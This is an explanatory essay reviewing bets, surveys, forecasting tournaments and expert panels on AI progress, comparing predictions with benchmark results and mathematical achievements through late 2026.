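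Marcus and Brundage both promised to donate their stakes whoever wins, so the loser pays nothing extra and gives up only the choice of charity. They also warned readers not to infer Marcus's beliefs from the odds, which reflected Brundage's confidence. Marcus's prediction in 2025 that no single system would manage more than four of the tasks by the end of that year, also recorded in *2025 in AI predictions*, is a better guide to what he thought.

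A panel of judges will decide the bet. They can allow some tailoring of a system to a task, using about $1 million of computing and ten weeks of a person's work, but ten completely separate systems would not count. There will be no official results until the judges rule, so the last column below is only an assessment of the evidence.

| Task | Offered to Musk | Agreed with Brundage | Status in December 2026 |
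|---|---|---|---|
| Follow a new film and explain it | Yes | Yes | Unresolved |
| Answer questions about a new novel | Yes | Yes | Unresolved, probably within reach |
| Write 10,000 lines of code without bugs | Yes | Yes | Length achieved, reliability in doubt |
| Translate proofs into checkable form | Yes | Yes, in an easier version | Unresolved, with strong progress |
| Cook in an unfamiliar kitchen | Yes | No | Unresolved |
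| Write obituaries and short biographies without inventions | No | Yes | Unresolved |
| Learn almost any new video game within hours | No | Yes | Partly shown |
| Write legal briefs without invented cases | No | Yes | Unresolved |
| Write Pulitzer-standard books | No | Yes | Not shown |
| Write Oscar-standard screenplays | No | Yes | Not shown |
| Make Nobel-standard discoveries | No | Yes | Open to dispute |

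The video game task has some of the best evidence. By June 2026, Claude Fable had finished Pokémon FireRed in about 50 hours of play, and GPT-6 Astra later learned the unfamiliar ARC-AGI-3 games in fewer moves than people. But "almost any" game is a high standard. In August, Planned Obsolescence found no sign that AI could match a skilled player at the card game Slay the Spire 2.

The programming task is difficult because it requires "bug-free" code. *I underestimated AI capabilities again*, from March 2026, describes AI agents that wrote a web browser and a C compiler, though "not perfectly". Redwood Research's *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks* predicts that by the end of 2026 AI will complete enormous software projects about half the time, but will be highly reliable only on much shorter ones. Even a programmer who averages one bug per 10,000 lines would write a bug-free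 10,000-line program only about 37% of the time.

Marcus and Brundage relaxed the proof task after the mathematician Daniel Litt raised concerns about it. The proofs may now rely only on results that are already in formal libraries or can be connected to them with a limited amount of further reading. A system has to translate all 20 test papers into formal code correctly. By August 2026, AI agents had produced formally checked solutions to more than a dozen open mathematical questions. This suggests that the task is realistic, but formalizing someone else's paper is different from proving a new result.

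The three prize-standard tasks may decide the bet. Brundage needs AI to do eight of the ten tasks, so even if it can do the other seven, he still needs one of these. The two writing tasks look least promising. Planned Obsolescence still described AI agents' prose as poor in August, although that remark was about research papers. Mathematics offers him a better chance, but the terms require "paradigm-shifting, Nobel-caliber scientific discoveries", and there is no Nobel Prize in mathematics, so the judges may have to decide whether a great proof is a scientific discovery.

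Marcus would be in a weaker position on the list he offered Musk. Around the time Metaculus forecasters made him the strong favourite against Brundage, they gave a 96% chance that AI would manage at least three of the achievements on that list before 2030.

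## Surveys, forecasting contests and expert panels

Surveys and forecasting contests, unlike bets, record many people's answers to the same question, so they can show whether a famous wrong prediction was one person's mistake or a common view. But the results depend on whom the organisers ask and who replies.

### Milestones described in words

Katja Grace of AI Impacts, a research group, asked machine-learning researchers in 2016, and again in mid-2022, when AI would reach many different milestones. Planned Obsolescence reviewed the answers in 2023 and found that the 2016 forecasts were reasonably well calibrated overall. AI improved more slowly than the researchers expected at games and robotics, and more quickly at language and programming.

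The 2022 forecasts were less accurate. The researchers expected AI to be years away from writing an essay for a high school history class and from outperforming an expert on open-ended factual questions that people can easily look up. According to Planned Obsolescence, ChatGPT and GPT-4 did both within months of the survey.

This doesn't show that researchers had become worse at forecasting, because the second survey took place just before an unusually large jump, which can make many answers wrong at once. A respondent's median date is the year by which they think a milestone has an even chance of happening, so about half of all milestones should arrive before their median dates. Ten early milestones would clearly show that respondents were too cautious if they came from ten separate advances, but would be closer to a single surprise if one new model caused them all.

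The wording also makes the answers hard to score. "Better than an expert" doesn't specify how much time the expert gets or who compares the answers. A lenient judge could say that ChatGPT passed in 2022, while a strict one could say that GPT-4 still failed in 2023 because it sometimes made things up. If a researcher had answered 2026, the lenient judge would consider the forecast four years too late, but the strict one might consider it about right.

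### Hypermind's contest

Benchmarks come with a scoring rule, which prevents most of these arguments. In August 2021 Jacob Steinhardt, a machine-learning professor whose group had made MATH, set up a contest on the forecasting platform Hypermind. Forecasters gave probability distributions for the best score on four benchmarks at the end of June in each of the next four years. Each benchmark had a $5,000 prize pool.

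For June 2022, the forecasters predicted scores of 12.7% on MATH and 57.1% on MMLU, the 57-subject multiple-choice test. The actual scores were 50.3% and about 68%, both in the far tail of the forecasters' distributions. They had thought it extremely unlikely that any model would pass even 20% on MATH by then, and had expected scores to pass 50% only by 2025. Steinhardt had found the 2025 forecast surprisingly high at the time.

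The forecasts for the other two benchmarks were more accurate. Models did somewhat better than predicted at recognising actions in short videos, and somewhat worse at classifying small pictures altered to fool them. The forecasters therefore did not underestimate progress on every benchmark, and their big mistakes were about language models.

The timing made the MATH forecast look worse than it might have. Google published Minerva's score of 50.3% on 30 June 2022, the day the forecasts came due. If Google had published a day later, the best score on the due date would have been about 7%, and the forecast of 12.7% would have looked slightly too optimistic. But the error would then have shown up the following year. The forecasters' real mistake was to give almost no probability to a sudden jump, although scores on other benchmarks had jumped in a similar way. On LAMBADA, a test of predicting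 the last word of a passage, the best score rose from 7.3% to 49% within a year of the benchmark's release.

Hypermind's software limited how wide a distribution forecasters could enter. Eli Lifland, who took part, thought this might have spoiled his MMLU forecast, but he didn't think it explained his MATH forecast, which he called "quite poor". Steinhardt had also paid about $2,500 for a separate forecast from Samotsvety, a group with a good record, who used software without this limit. They gave only about a one in four chance that the best MATH score in 2026 would be above 50.3%, a score Minerva reached in 2022.

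Machine-learning researchers would probably have done no better than the Hypermind forecasters. When Steinhardt's group released MATH, at least one person told them it was pointless because the problems were so far beyond what models could do. Steinhardt thought he expected faster progress than most of his colleagues, but he had still expected less progress than the forecasters did. However, hardly any researchers had recorded predictions, so this is mostly one person's impression of his field.

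In July 2022 Steinhardt published his own forecasts of the best MATH and MMLU scores for June 2023. He looked at past trends and also listed specific ways to improve the best existing models, such as making them larger or training them on more mathematics, and estimated how many points each might add. The best MATH score rose to 69.6%, the 41st percentile of his distribution, meaning he had given a 41% chance to a score that low or lower. The MMLU result, 86.4%, was at his 66th percentile.

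Two results near the middle of a distribution were a great improvement on the previous year, but they can't prove that someone is well calibrated. Steinhardt's reasons also held up fairly well, although he forgot that larger models would be trained on more data. The crowd on the forecasting site Metaculus did about as well as he did. Hypermind's forecasters did well on MATH this time but again missed badly on MMLU, with a median forecast of about 72.5%. Steinhardt had said publicly that this was too low, because combining two existing methods would probably give 74.2%.

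Extending the latest trend would not have given an accurate forecast either. MATH scores had risen by 43 points in a year, and another rise of that size would have put the best model at about 94% in June 2023, far above the actual result.

### Superforecasters and domain experts

Unlike Steinhardt's contest, a larger one held from June to October 2022 compared different kinds of forecaster. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* describes how 169 people made predictions about AI, climate change, nuclear war and pandemics. Some were experts in one of these subjects. Others were superforecasters, people with top records in earlier, mostly geopolitical, forecasting tournaments. The participants tried to persuade each other and could then change their answers.

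By mid-2025, 38 of the 172 questions had known outcomes. Four of them were about AI tests, and Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* gives the probability that each group had assigned to what happened:

| Outcome | Superforecasters | Domain experts |
|---|---|---|
| Score reached on MATH | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Score reached on MMLU | 7.2% | 25.0% |
| Score reached on QuALITY, a test of questions about long texts | 20.1% | 43.5% |
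| Gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |
| Average | 9.7% | 24.6% |

For the olympiad, the superforecasters' Brier score was (1 − 0.023)² = 0.955, and the experts' was (1 − 0.086)² = 0.835. Both are far worse than the 0.25 that a 50% forecast would have scored. Paul Christiano gave the same event slightly less than 8%, about the same as the experts, so his forecast was close to typical for people who knew the field.

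The two Brier scores are similar, but the experts gave the gold medal 3.7 times the probability that the superforecasters did. An observer who had trusted the groups equally on this kind of question should now give the experts 79% of the weight. The experts also did better on the other three outcomes, but the four outcomes were not separate tests of judgement, because all of them depended on the same rapid improvement in language models. Multiplying the four ratios together would therefore greatly overstate the case for the experts, favoring them by about 65 to 1.

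Better information explains some of the experts' lead. In the first round, the superforecasters gave a 5% chance that the best MATH score would be above 55% in 2024. Minerva reached 50.3% around the time they answered, and most of them had apparently not noticed. They later raised their forecasts, and one participant cited Steinhardt's contest as a warning not to underestimate progress. One insider skipped the MMLU question because he already knew GPT-4's score, months before OpenAI published it.

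Both groups also seem to have expected too little investment. According to Planned Obsolescence, they predicted that the most expensive training run in 2030 would cost about $100–180 million, while its author expected a cost above $1 billion by 2025. A reader who checked the tournament's report added that the experts had started with a much higher forecast and lowered it after talking to the superforecasters. The discussion probably made the experts' forecast on this question worse.

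The same people were too optimistic about green technology, so general caution about technology doesn't explain their errors on AI. Hydrogen made with renewable electricity cost $7.50 per kilogram in 2024, while the superforecasters' median forecast was $4.50 and the experts' was $3.50. Machines that remove carbon dioxide from the air captured 0.01 million tonnes that year, while the superforecasters forecast 0.32 million and the experts 0.60 million. The experts expected more progress than the superforecasters in both fields, which made their forecasts more accurate on AI but less accurate on these two green technologies.

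Over all 38 questions, the two groups were about equally accurate. Individual forecasters did much better than a sample of the educated public, but they did not beat two simple rules, one that assumed nothing would change and one that extended the current trend. The median of everyone's forecasts was considerably more accurate than individual forecasts. There was weak evidence that it beat the no-change rule, but it did not beat the trend rule.

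The Forecasting Research Institute points out that these rules did well partly because many questions were about rare events that didn't happen or numbers that move slowly. Language-model benchmarks fit neither description, and the no-change rule would have predicted that MATH scores would stay at about 50%. Extending a trend in scores over time worked for Epoch AI's FrontierMath projection, but extending a trend in model size had failed for MATH.

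More of the tournament's questions resolve in 2030. One is whether the philosopher Nick Bostrom will have affirmed by then that artificial general intelligence exists. The superforecasters gave this a 1% chance and the experts 9%.

### A survey of people who expected fast progress

Between 30 November 2024 and 20 January 2025, the website AI Digest asked visitors how well AI would do on five benchmarks by the end of 2025. AI Digest's *How 2025 AI Forecasts Fared So Far* reports 421 respondents. Most came through the site's newsletter and its posts on X, and they were not typical experts. Epoch AI's review of the results describes them as fairly junior: 73% claimed some experience in AI, but most of those had five years or less. Half of all respondents expected machines to do every task better and more cheaply than people by 2030.

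| Benchmark | Best score when the survey opened | Median forecast | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench (machine-learning research problems) | 0.60 | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| SWE-bench Verified (software repair) | 55% | 88% | 80.9% |
| Cybench (cybersecurity competition tasks) | 35% | 62% | 82% |
| OSWorld (simple computer tasks) | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% |
| FrontierMath | 2% | 40% | 40.7% |

These forecasts were much more accurate than Hypermind's first attempt. On the four benchmarks with percentage scores, models did about seven points better than predicted on average, compared with 38 points better on MATH in 2022. On RE-Bench, where the starting code scores 0 and human experts score 1, the forecast was almost exact. But that result covers only five of the seven problems and one model, Gemini 3 Pro. Epoch AI thinks other leading models might have scored higher.

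The median FrontierMath forecast of 40% was within a point of the result, but only because of respondents who already knew about o3's score. OpenAI announced that score, about 24%, three weeks after the survey opened. Most people who had answered by then had predicted less than 24% for the end of 2025, so o3 had exceeded their forecasts a year early. Since the overall median was 40%, the median among those who answered after the announcement must have been at least 40%.

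The result also came from the version of the test that Epoch AI had not yet corrected. With the right answer key, the respondents would probably have looked too cautious.

The forecasts were furthest off on Cybench. Some respondents thought its tasks sounded hard and didn't look at how fast scores were rising. Others expected AI companies to avoid publishing high scores, because a model that is good at these tasks might help criminals and attract unwelcome attention. The survey also listed the best score so far as 35%, although the US AI Safety Institute had already measured 45% for OpenAI's o1. Anyone who added the expected progress to the listed score would have been about ten points too low, which is half of the error.

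Respondents forecast a score of 88% on SWE-bench Verified, but the actual score was 81%. They argued that companies were competing hard on this benchmark, that reasoning models suited it, and that scores usually rise quickly once they start rising. Epoch AI thinks these arguments were sensible and isn't sure why the score wasn't higher. It estimates that only 5–10% of the tasks are faulty, which would not fully explain the result. Different models had together solved 87% of the tasks, close to the forecast, but no single model could reliably solve that many.

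Epoch AI describes the OSWorld forecast as fairly close. The official result was 66.3% at the time, but it was later corrected to 72.6%, which makes the respondents' forecast almost 13 points too low.

The results could reflect the respondents' outlook more than their skill, because a group that expects fast progress will do well in any year when progress is fast. But respondents who expected human-level AI by 2030 predicted higher benchmark scores than the rest and were no more accurate, which counts against this explanation. Despite their optimism, the respondents also underestimated AI companies' revenue. They expected OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI to have combined annualised revenue of $16 billion by the end of 2025, and the actual figure was $30.4 billion.

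### What "23%" meant

The Forecasting Research Institute started a larger and more carefully chosen panel in June 2025. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) describes 339 experts, including leading computer scientists, economists, staff at AI companies and policy researchers. About 60 superforecasters and 1,400 members of the public answer the same questions roughly once a month. The organisers pay the experts $2,000 a year for full participation, and the median expert spent 44 minutes on each of the first surveys.

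One early question was what the best score on Tiers 1–3 of FrontierMath would be by the end of 2030. The best score at the time was 19%. The median expert predicted 75%, and the median member of the public predicted 50%. The institute also reported in its summary that 23% of experts expected saturation, a share of respondents that is easy to misread as a 23% chance.

Murphy and colleagues explain in a footnote that experts who "expect saturation" are those whose own median forecast was at least 90%. The share of such experts can be very different from the average probability that experts give to a score that high. If every expert thought there was a 45% chance that some model would reach 90%, each expert's median would be below 90% and the share expecting saturation would be zero, even though the panel thought saturation was almost as likely as not.

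The same project produced another 23% figure, which the institute first reported wrongly, unlike the FrontierMath one. It announced that the average expert saw a "23% chance" of rapid AI progress by 2030, a scenario in which AI would write prize-worthy novels and outcompete any human software engineer (Forecasting Research Institute). But the survey had asked what share of the panel would say in 2030 that this scenario best matched reality. Someone who expects 30% of the panel to choose a scenario answers "30%" whether they are 99% or 51% sure of that. After readers pointed this out, the institute changed the wording to say that the average expert expected 23% of panellists to choose the rapid scenario.

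The FrontierMath forecast failed quickly. Claude Fable 5 scored 87% on the first three tiers in June 2026, less than a year after the panel had answered and four and a half years before the deadline. This was three points below the panel's 90% threshold for saturation. GPT-6 Astra then scored 97.6% on the harder Tier 4 in September, so scores on the easier tiers have probably passed 90%. The 23% of experts who expected saturation by 2030 were therefore much closer than the majority, although they too had allowed five years.

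The errors in FrontierMath complicate this a little, because they may have made the median expert's prediction of 75% impossible to reach. The experts also trusted the answer key too much, and if Epoch AI had never checked the problems, the errors would have partly hidden how much the experts underestimated AI.

The same panel made similar errors in later surveys. In late 2025, the median expert expected the best score on LiveCodeBench Pro, a benchmark of competitive programming problems, to reach 33% by the end of 2030. GPT-5.2 reached that level soon after the survey closed, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research*.

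The panel's survey of April and May 2026 used a different kind of measure, the length of software task that a model can complete with 80% success. METR, a research organisation, estimates this length in terms of the time a human expert would need. The best model stood at 1.5 hours when the survey opened. Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* gives median forecasts of 3.4 hours from experts and 3.5 hours from superforecasters by the end of 2026. On 8 May, before the survey closed, METR published a result of 3 hours and 6 minutes for a preview of Anthropic's Mythos model.

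The experts were also asked when a model would reach eight hours, and their median answer was 2030. Their two answers fit together badly. The number of doublings between two lengths of task is

log₂(later length / earlier length).

Going from 1.5 to 3.4 hours and going from 3.4 to 8 hours each take 1.2 doublings. The experts expected the first to take about eight months, or one doubling every seven months, and the second to take three to four years. The median expert was thus predicting that progress would stay fast until the end of the year and then become about five times slower. The superforecasters' date of 2028 implies a much milder slowdown. Some slowdown is possible, but the experts' short-term forecast does not include one.

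### Odds on a Millennium Prize problem

In 2000 the Clay Mathematics Institute offered $1 million for a solution to each of seven famous problems, and mathematicians had solved only one by 2025. Between 18 August and 15 September 2025, 277 of the panel's experts estimated the chance that AI would solve another or "substantially assist" in solving it. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Wave 2* (2025) reports median estimates of 10% by 2027, 20% by 2030 and 60% by 2040.

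The experts disagreed widely. For 2040, a quarter gave estimates of 81% or more and another quarter gave 30% or less. Those with high estimates often cited Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, who had said in January 2025 that his company was close to solving one of the problems. Those with low estimates replied that olympiad problems have known solution methods, while these problems can take up whole careers. Several thought that language models could never solve one and that AI would need "entirely new architectures". The president of the Clay Institute had said that June that AI was "very far away" from contributing anything serious.

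AI solved one of the problems within a year of the survey. On 8 September 2026, OpenAI published a proof about the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids move. OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026) shows that a smooth flow can develop a singularity in finite time, settling a question that had been open for roughly 90 years. OpenAI also released a version of the proof in Lean, a programming language that lets a computer check every step.

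OpenAI's researchers had set an unreleased model to work on all six remaining Millennium Prize problems a week earlier, eventually running as many as 10,000 copies at once. "We didn't expect it to solve any," the researcher Noam Brown said, according to The Pioneer's *OpenAI says its AI has solved the Navier-Stokes Millennium Prize problem* (2026). Two mathematicians, Tristan Buckmaster and Levent Alpöge, had spent nearly a year on closely related problems with the help of AI, and Buckmaster questioned whether OpenAI's model had benefited from their work. The dispute affects who gets credit but hardly affects the forecast, because the panel's question also counted proofs that people had found with substantial help from AI.

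The Riemann hypothesis, which dates from 1859, followed on 20 November. It sets a tight limit on how far the number of primes below any given number can differ from a standard estimate. Alpöge, who works at Anthropic, proved it with Claude. He says he guided the search and Claude made a crucial suggestion late in the argument (MoveTheNeedle.news, *AI-assisted proof of the Riemann hypothesis passes independent checks*, 2026). The proof is 17 million lines of Lean, and independent mathematicians confirmed it the next day with several proof-checking programs (Williams, *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math’s most famous problem*, 2026).

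The median expert's 10% forecast for 2027 was bad on an ordinary reading of the question, with a Brier score of 0.81, but under the panel's rules it will probably get a very good score of 0.01. The panel counts a problem as solved only when the Clay Institute says so, and the institute requires publication in a suitable outlet, a wait of at least two years and general acceptance among mathematicians. No proof from 2026 can meet those conditions by the end of 2027, so the official outcome should be "no".

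Dan Mayland, a superforecaster who is also on the panel, had noticed this in advance. In Forecasting Research Institute's *A Professional Superforecaster Walks Us Through His AI Progress Forecasts*, he gave 2% for 2027, 40% for 2030 and 80% for 2040. He gave 2% almost entirely because of the two-year wait. He was much more optimistic than the median panellist about the later dates, partly because of Hassabis's statement and partly because he worried that problems people find extremely hard might be easier for a machine.

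The outcome of the 2030 question is still uncertain. To count, a proof has to be published by the end of 2028, and the Clay Institute then has to act promptly. The institute took more than seven years to act after the Poincaré conjecture, the only earlier success, was solved. The Riemann proof came out as computer code without a conventional paper, so its two-year wait may not have begun. If these delays make the answer no, experts who gave 20% because they expected them will have reasoned better than those who gave 20% because they thought AI couldn't do creative mathematics, who will have been right by luck.

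The 2040 forecast best shows what the panel thought about AI itself, because a delay of a few years matters little over such a long period. The median expert gave a 40% chance that AI would not make a decisive contribution to any of these problems within 15 years, but AI made two such contributions in about 14 months.

Metaculus' *When will AI solve a Millennium Problem* (2024) used stricter terms. It asks when an AI working independently will solve one of the problems and have the proof published in a peer-reviewed journal. The median answer was December 2035, though only 17 people had taken part. The Navier–Stokes proof seems to meet the first condition, so the date now depends mostly on how quickly a journal publishes the proof.

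### Forecasts about AI forecasters

The panel also predicted when AI would forecast better than the superforecasters on ForecastBench, a benchmark run by the Forecasting Research Institute. Some of its questions come from regularly updated data, such as share prices or economic statistics, and others from prediction markets. The answers aren't yet known when a system makes its forecast, so they can't be in its training data.

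In results published in February 2026, the median superforecaster expected AI to beat the superforecasters' score by 2028. The median expert expected this by 2030, and the median member of the public by 2033.

Good Judgment, a company that sells superforecasters' predictions, objected to superforecasters being called "bullish" on AI. Its *What Superforecasters Actually Said About ForecastBench* says many had predicted that AI would win early because they thought the benchmark favoured machines. Many questions are about weather, sports or financial data, where quick access to information helps more than judgement. The superforecasters also made their predictions only once, in 2024, on different questions from the ones AI systems now answer. The institute adjusts the Brier scores for difficulty, since a score of 0.10 is less impressive on easy questions than on hard ones, but each adjustment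 adds uncertainty.

In July 2026, five months after the survey results came out, Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reported that several AI systems were statistically indistinguishable from the superforecasters. The best system, from Cassi AI, searched for recent information and then combined forecasts from several models. If it were exactly as accurate as the superforecasters, a gap at least as large as the observed one would appear by chance 41% of the time. The figure was about 15% for the systems from xAI and Google DeepMind.

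These figures don't prove that the systems are equally good, because a test with too few questions would also fail to detect a difference. The panel had also forecast when AI would *beat* the superforecasters, and the institute says its results fit parity better than a win. The forecast of 2028 is therefore still open. It now looks cautious, and the public's forecast of 2033 looks very cautious.

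Good Judgment had written that superforecasters were almost 50% more accurate than the nearest AI system on questions from prediction markets, which depend more on judgement about unusual events. That argument had already lost most of its force by July, when Cassi AI's system ranked above the superforecasters' median forecast on those questions. Good Judgment has an obvious interest in the answer, but the superforecasters on the panel had raised many of the same objections before there was any result to explain away.

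The objection about luck is harder to dismiss. The institute tests many systems every two weeks, and one respondent warned that "eventually one will fall under this mark by chance". Suppose 20 systems are all slightly worse than the superforecasters, and each has a 5% chance of ranking above them through luck. If their results were independent, the chance that at least one would do so is

1 − 0.95²⁰ ≈ 64%.

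In July, 17 submissions ranked above the superforecasters on an early leaderboard for the data questions, and luck is a weaker explanation when so many do well at once. But some came from the same developers and probably made similar forecasts, so the 17 results are not independent. Machines were also expected to do best on data questions. The main problem, which the institute acknowledges, is still that the human baseline is old. The institute planned to collect new predictions from superforecasters in autumn 2026, which would let it compare people and machines on the same questions for the first time in two years.

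## Tests that lasted and forecasts that were too optimistic

Many of the best-known benchmark forecasts underestimated AI, but some overestimated it. For example, AI Digest's respondents overestimated the year-end score on SWE-bench Verified, and larger collections of forecasts contain many overestimates too.

### Where forecasters expected too much

In 2019 Open Philanthropy, a grant-making organisation, commissioned a set of questions from Metaculus that became the AI Progress Tournament. The deadlines ranged from six months to more than six years ahead. By June 2023, 69 of the 111 questions had clear answers, and overall the forecasts were not systematically too high or too low. But forecasters underestimated progress on benchmarks and overestimated growth in computing power and in the number of research papers. They also slightly overestimated economic indicators, though that could be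 chance.

Some of the overestimates are weak evidence about AI. One measure of computing power was the speed of the world's top supercomputers, which mostly run scientific simulations. The largest misses on computing happened because graphics chips became more expensive, probably due to pandemic shortages and demand from cryptocurrency miners.

The forecasts were not very informative in either direction. Metaculus scored the numerical ones roughly as

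log₂(p / u),

where p is the probability density that the forecast gave to the true value and u is the density under a flat forecast, which treats every value in the allowed range as equally likely. The average score was 0.70, which corresponds to giving the truth about 1.6 times the flat density. The average for all numerical questions on the site was 2.17, or about 4.5 times, although many of the AI questions closed unusually far ahead of their answers.

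A faulty test can also make forecasters look too optimistic. Metaculus' *Will an AI achieve >85% performance on the FrontierMath benchmark before 2026?* drew 293 forecasters and resolved to no. The best score at the end of 2025 was about 41%, and even the share of problems solved in any run was only 57% when Epoch AI counted in October. Forecasters who gave the question a low probability were right, but partly because of errors in the test. One argument for doubt on the question's page was that about 10% of the problems probably had errors. Epoch AI later flagged fatal errors in about a third, so even a perfect system might have fallen short of 85%. Less than six months after the deadline, Claude Fable 5 scored 87% on the corrected problems.

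*2025 in AI predictions* provides better evidence of over-optimism. In it, the blogger Jessica Taylor checked 12 predictions about that year and rated nine false, mostly false or likely false because AI had done less than predicted. Another was partly correct, and Gary Marcus's sceptical prediction about his own task list was right. The last was from Taylor herself, who in 2023 had asked for a sequence of 20 words in which exactly two words appear twice in a row and exactly two appear three times in a row. She expected models to keep failing at some similar task that people find easy, but later wrote that she had underestimated them, especially reasoning models.

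Most of the nine failures were about broad effects, such as an AI agent replacing half of all white-collar jobs within six months, but one concerned a benchmark. An X user predicted a score of 75% on Humanity's Last Exam by the end of 2025. The best score at that point was 37.2%, and the highest OpenAI listed the following September was 65.0%. In another failed forecast, Aidan McLau gave a 60% chance that an OpenAI reasoning model would solve a Millennium Prize problem in 2025. His Brier score was 0.36, worse than a 50% forecast would have earned, yet an OpenAI model solved the Navier–Stokes problem only eight months after his deadline. His forecast was a much better guide to the timing than that of the expert panel, whose median member gave a 10% chance by 2027.

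Taylor points out that people who expect AI to impress soon are more likely to make notable predictions about the next year or two, so a collection like hers will tend to be too optimistic. She also calls her collection of predictions made in 2025 a convenience sample. Nine failures out of 12 are therefore a reason to doubt confident short-term predictions of transformation, but they can't show that experts as a group expect too much.

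### Problems that nobody had solved

Forecasts can be too high because a benchmark is harder than it looks, and one way to make a benchmark hard is to ask questions that nobody has answered. Adamczewski and Bloom did this with FrontierMath Erdős, a set of 68 conjectures that were all open in August 2026. A model has to prove or disprove each one in Lean, so a computer can check the result. Most of the conjectures come from Paul Erdős, a Hungarian mathematician who posed hundreds of problems.

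Thomas Bloom runs the website that catalogues these problems. According to Quanta Magazine (2026), he had hoped that modern techniques would clear up the obscure ones and leave "a core of interesting, difficult problems" that would show the limits of mathematicians' knowledge. For the benchmark, he chose what he considered the hardest and most interesting of the 652 that were still open, with no upper limit on difficulty.

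Each model got one attempt per problem, with a budget of $300 and 72 hours. GPT-6 Astra scored 3% and the other four models scored zero. Astra also disproved the oldest problem in the set during the same run, but doing so cost $405, which was over the budget.

That problem dates from 1931, when Erdős was 18. Take n whole numbers between 1 and N, and suppose that no two different selections from them have the same sum. The numbers 1, 2, 4 and 8 have this property. Doubling like this gives N = 0.5 × 2ⁿ, and the best earlier construction had reduced the factor to about 0.22. Erdős conjectured that the factor could not be made arbitrarily small. Astra proved that for any ε > 0, however small, there are such sets with

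N ≤ ε · 2ⁿ.

Epoch AI spent over $220,000 on less systematic attempts with larger budgets, which raised the number of conjectures Astra had solved to five of the 68. Astra tried 56 of the other 63 between two and five times each and solved none. Epoch AI's *Announcing FrontierMath Erdős* (2026) concluded that AI breakthroughs on such problems were "real but still fairly uncommon".

That conclusion looked dated two months later. By 29 October, 17 of the 68 conjectures (25%) had solutions from some source, according to Epoch AI's page for the benchmark, many of them from a single release of proofs by OpenAI. Twelve of the 17 were new since the launch paper. Astra had repeatedly attempted all but seven of the conjectures, so at least five of the new solutions must be to conjectures on which it had failed at least twice. The 25% is not a benchmark score, since OpenAI did not work under the $300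 limit, but the new solutions show that repeated failure by the best available model was a poor guide to whether a conjecture would stay unsolved for even two months.

The makers did not say how long the problems would last. Bloom predicted that an AI solution would very probably contain important new ideas, though he allowed that some problems might have surprisingly simple solutions. It is too early to judge his prediction, because mathematicians have only begun to study the five solutions. One of Astra's disproofs uses an elementary argument, but that argument could still be new.

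The low launch score also reflects the cost of writing proofs that a computer can check, because a model could find the right argument and run out of money while formalising it. When an OpenAI model disproved another of Erdős's conjectures in May 2026, the ordinary proof took 18 pages. The later Lean version took 1.2 million lines, mostly because Lean's library lacked a result that the paper could cite.

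Epoch AI's other benchmark of unsolved mathematics, FrontierMath: Open Problems, avoids this by requiring objects that an ordinary program can test. One problem calls for a polynomial with a certain kind of symmetry, which is easy to check but extremely hard to find. The pilot version of January 2026 had 14 problems. The mathematician who contributed each one guessed how long the person best able to solve it would have to work on it full time to have a 50% chance of success. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath* reports guesses ranging from 1–4 weeks to 3–10 years, which the contributors thought might be no better than noise.

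GPT-5.2 Pro and Gemini 3 Deep Think solved easier variants with known answers but showed little promise on the open problems themselves. Sometimes they identified a problem as open and stopped trying to solve it. GPT-5.4 Pro then solved an open problem about hypergraphs, and Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6 could also solve it at least some of the time, according to Epoch AI's *First AI solution on FrontierMath*.

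Epoch AI removed that problem from the benchmark in July because it decided "in hindsight" that the problem was not notable enough. In January it had published a list of caveats so that nobody could accuse it of changing its standards later, but this reason was not on the list. The judgement may well be right, but it would have been much more convincing before a model solved the problem.

In August, people working with AI solved two much better-known problems. Three people working with Claude constructed a Hadamard matrix of order 668, a square table of 1s and −1s in which any two rows agree in exactly half of their places. The other problem was the polynomial, which Epoch AI had rated a "major advance", one step below a breakthrough. Its solvers said they could not draw a sharp line between the human and machine contributions, and Epoch AI first recorded it as a human solution. In September,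 according to the change log on its *FrontierMath* page, Epoch AI introduced a "human + AI" label for problems that people would probably not have solved without AI. It suggested counting these as AI solutions when a study needs a yes-or-no answer about whether AI solved a problem.

Epoch AI does not give models percentage scores on Open Problems. It retires each problem once someone solves it, and it has expanded the set to 50. It also estimates in *About FrontierMath* that between 10% and 40% of the problems have no solution that its programs could accept. A benchmark built like this will always look mostly unsolved, so its survival is evidence about AI only if someone also counts the retired problems.

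The three mathematicians on its editorial board made predictions around the time of the full launch in July 2026. Bloom expected batches of solutions when new models came out, with long quiet periods in between. Daniel Litt expected a burst of easier solutions over the next months and years, then a lull. OpenAI's October release, though mostly about other problems, fits the first half of both predictions, and no lull has come yet.

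Dan Romik's prediction was more specific. He expected at least one dramatic AI result within a year, and one came within weeks. But he also expected that for at least the next year any breakthrough proofs would be "fairly short" and would mostly be counterexamples or rare objects. He explained the benchmark's limits in his Epoch AI commentary by noting that a disproof of the Riemann hypothesis would suit its format but a proof would not. Levent Alpöge and Claude proved the Riemann hypothesis that November, in 17 million lines of Lean.

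### Judging research and doing paid work

The other two tests cover work that can't be checked with a proof. In TASTE, which Baig, Joren and Benton published in August 2026, a model reads two proposals for AI safety research and must choose the better one. On 92 pairs, the best model agreed with the experts' choices 60% of the time, compared with an estimated 77% for people.

A model that tossed a coin on every pair would have a standard error of

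√(0.5 × 0.5 / 92) ≈ 5.2 points,

so it would land between about 40% and 60% in 19 runs out of 20. The best score at launch was therefore only just distinguishable from guessing. In November Sarah Wang reran the test on newer models in *GPT-6.2 Astra scores below chance on TASTE*. Two of them scored near chance and one scored below it. This is the only one of the four tests on which newer models did worse, but a drop of ten points on 92 pairs could easily be luck. The gap between models and people is firmer, since 60% is more than three standard errors below 77%, provided that the human estimate is sound.

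Even the experts' choices are an unreliable standard. If people agree with them only 77% of the time, a model with excellent judgement might also score around 77%, and one that recognised merits the experts had missed would score lower. Judging proposals by whether they led to good research would be a better test, but it would take years.

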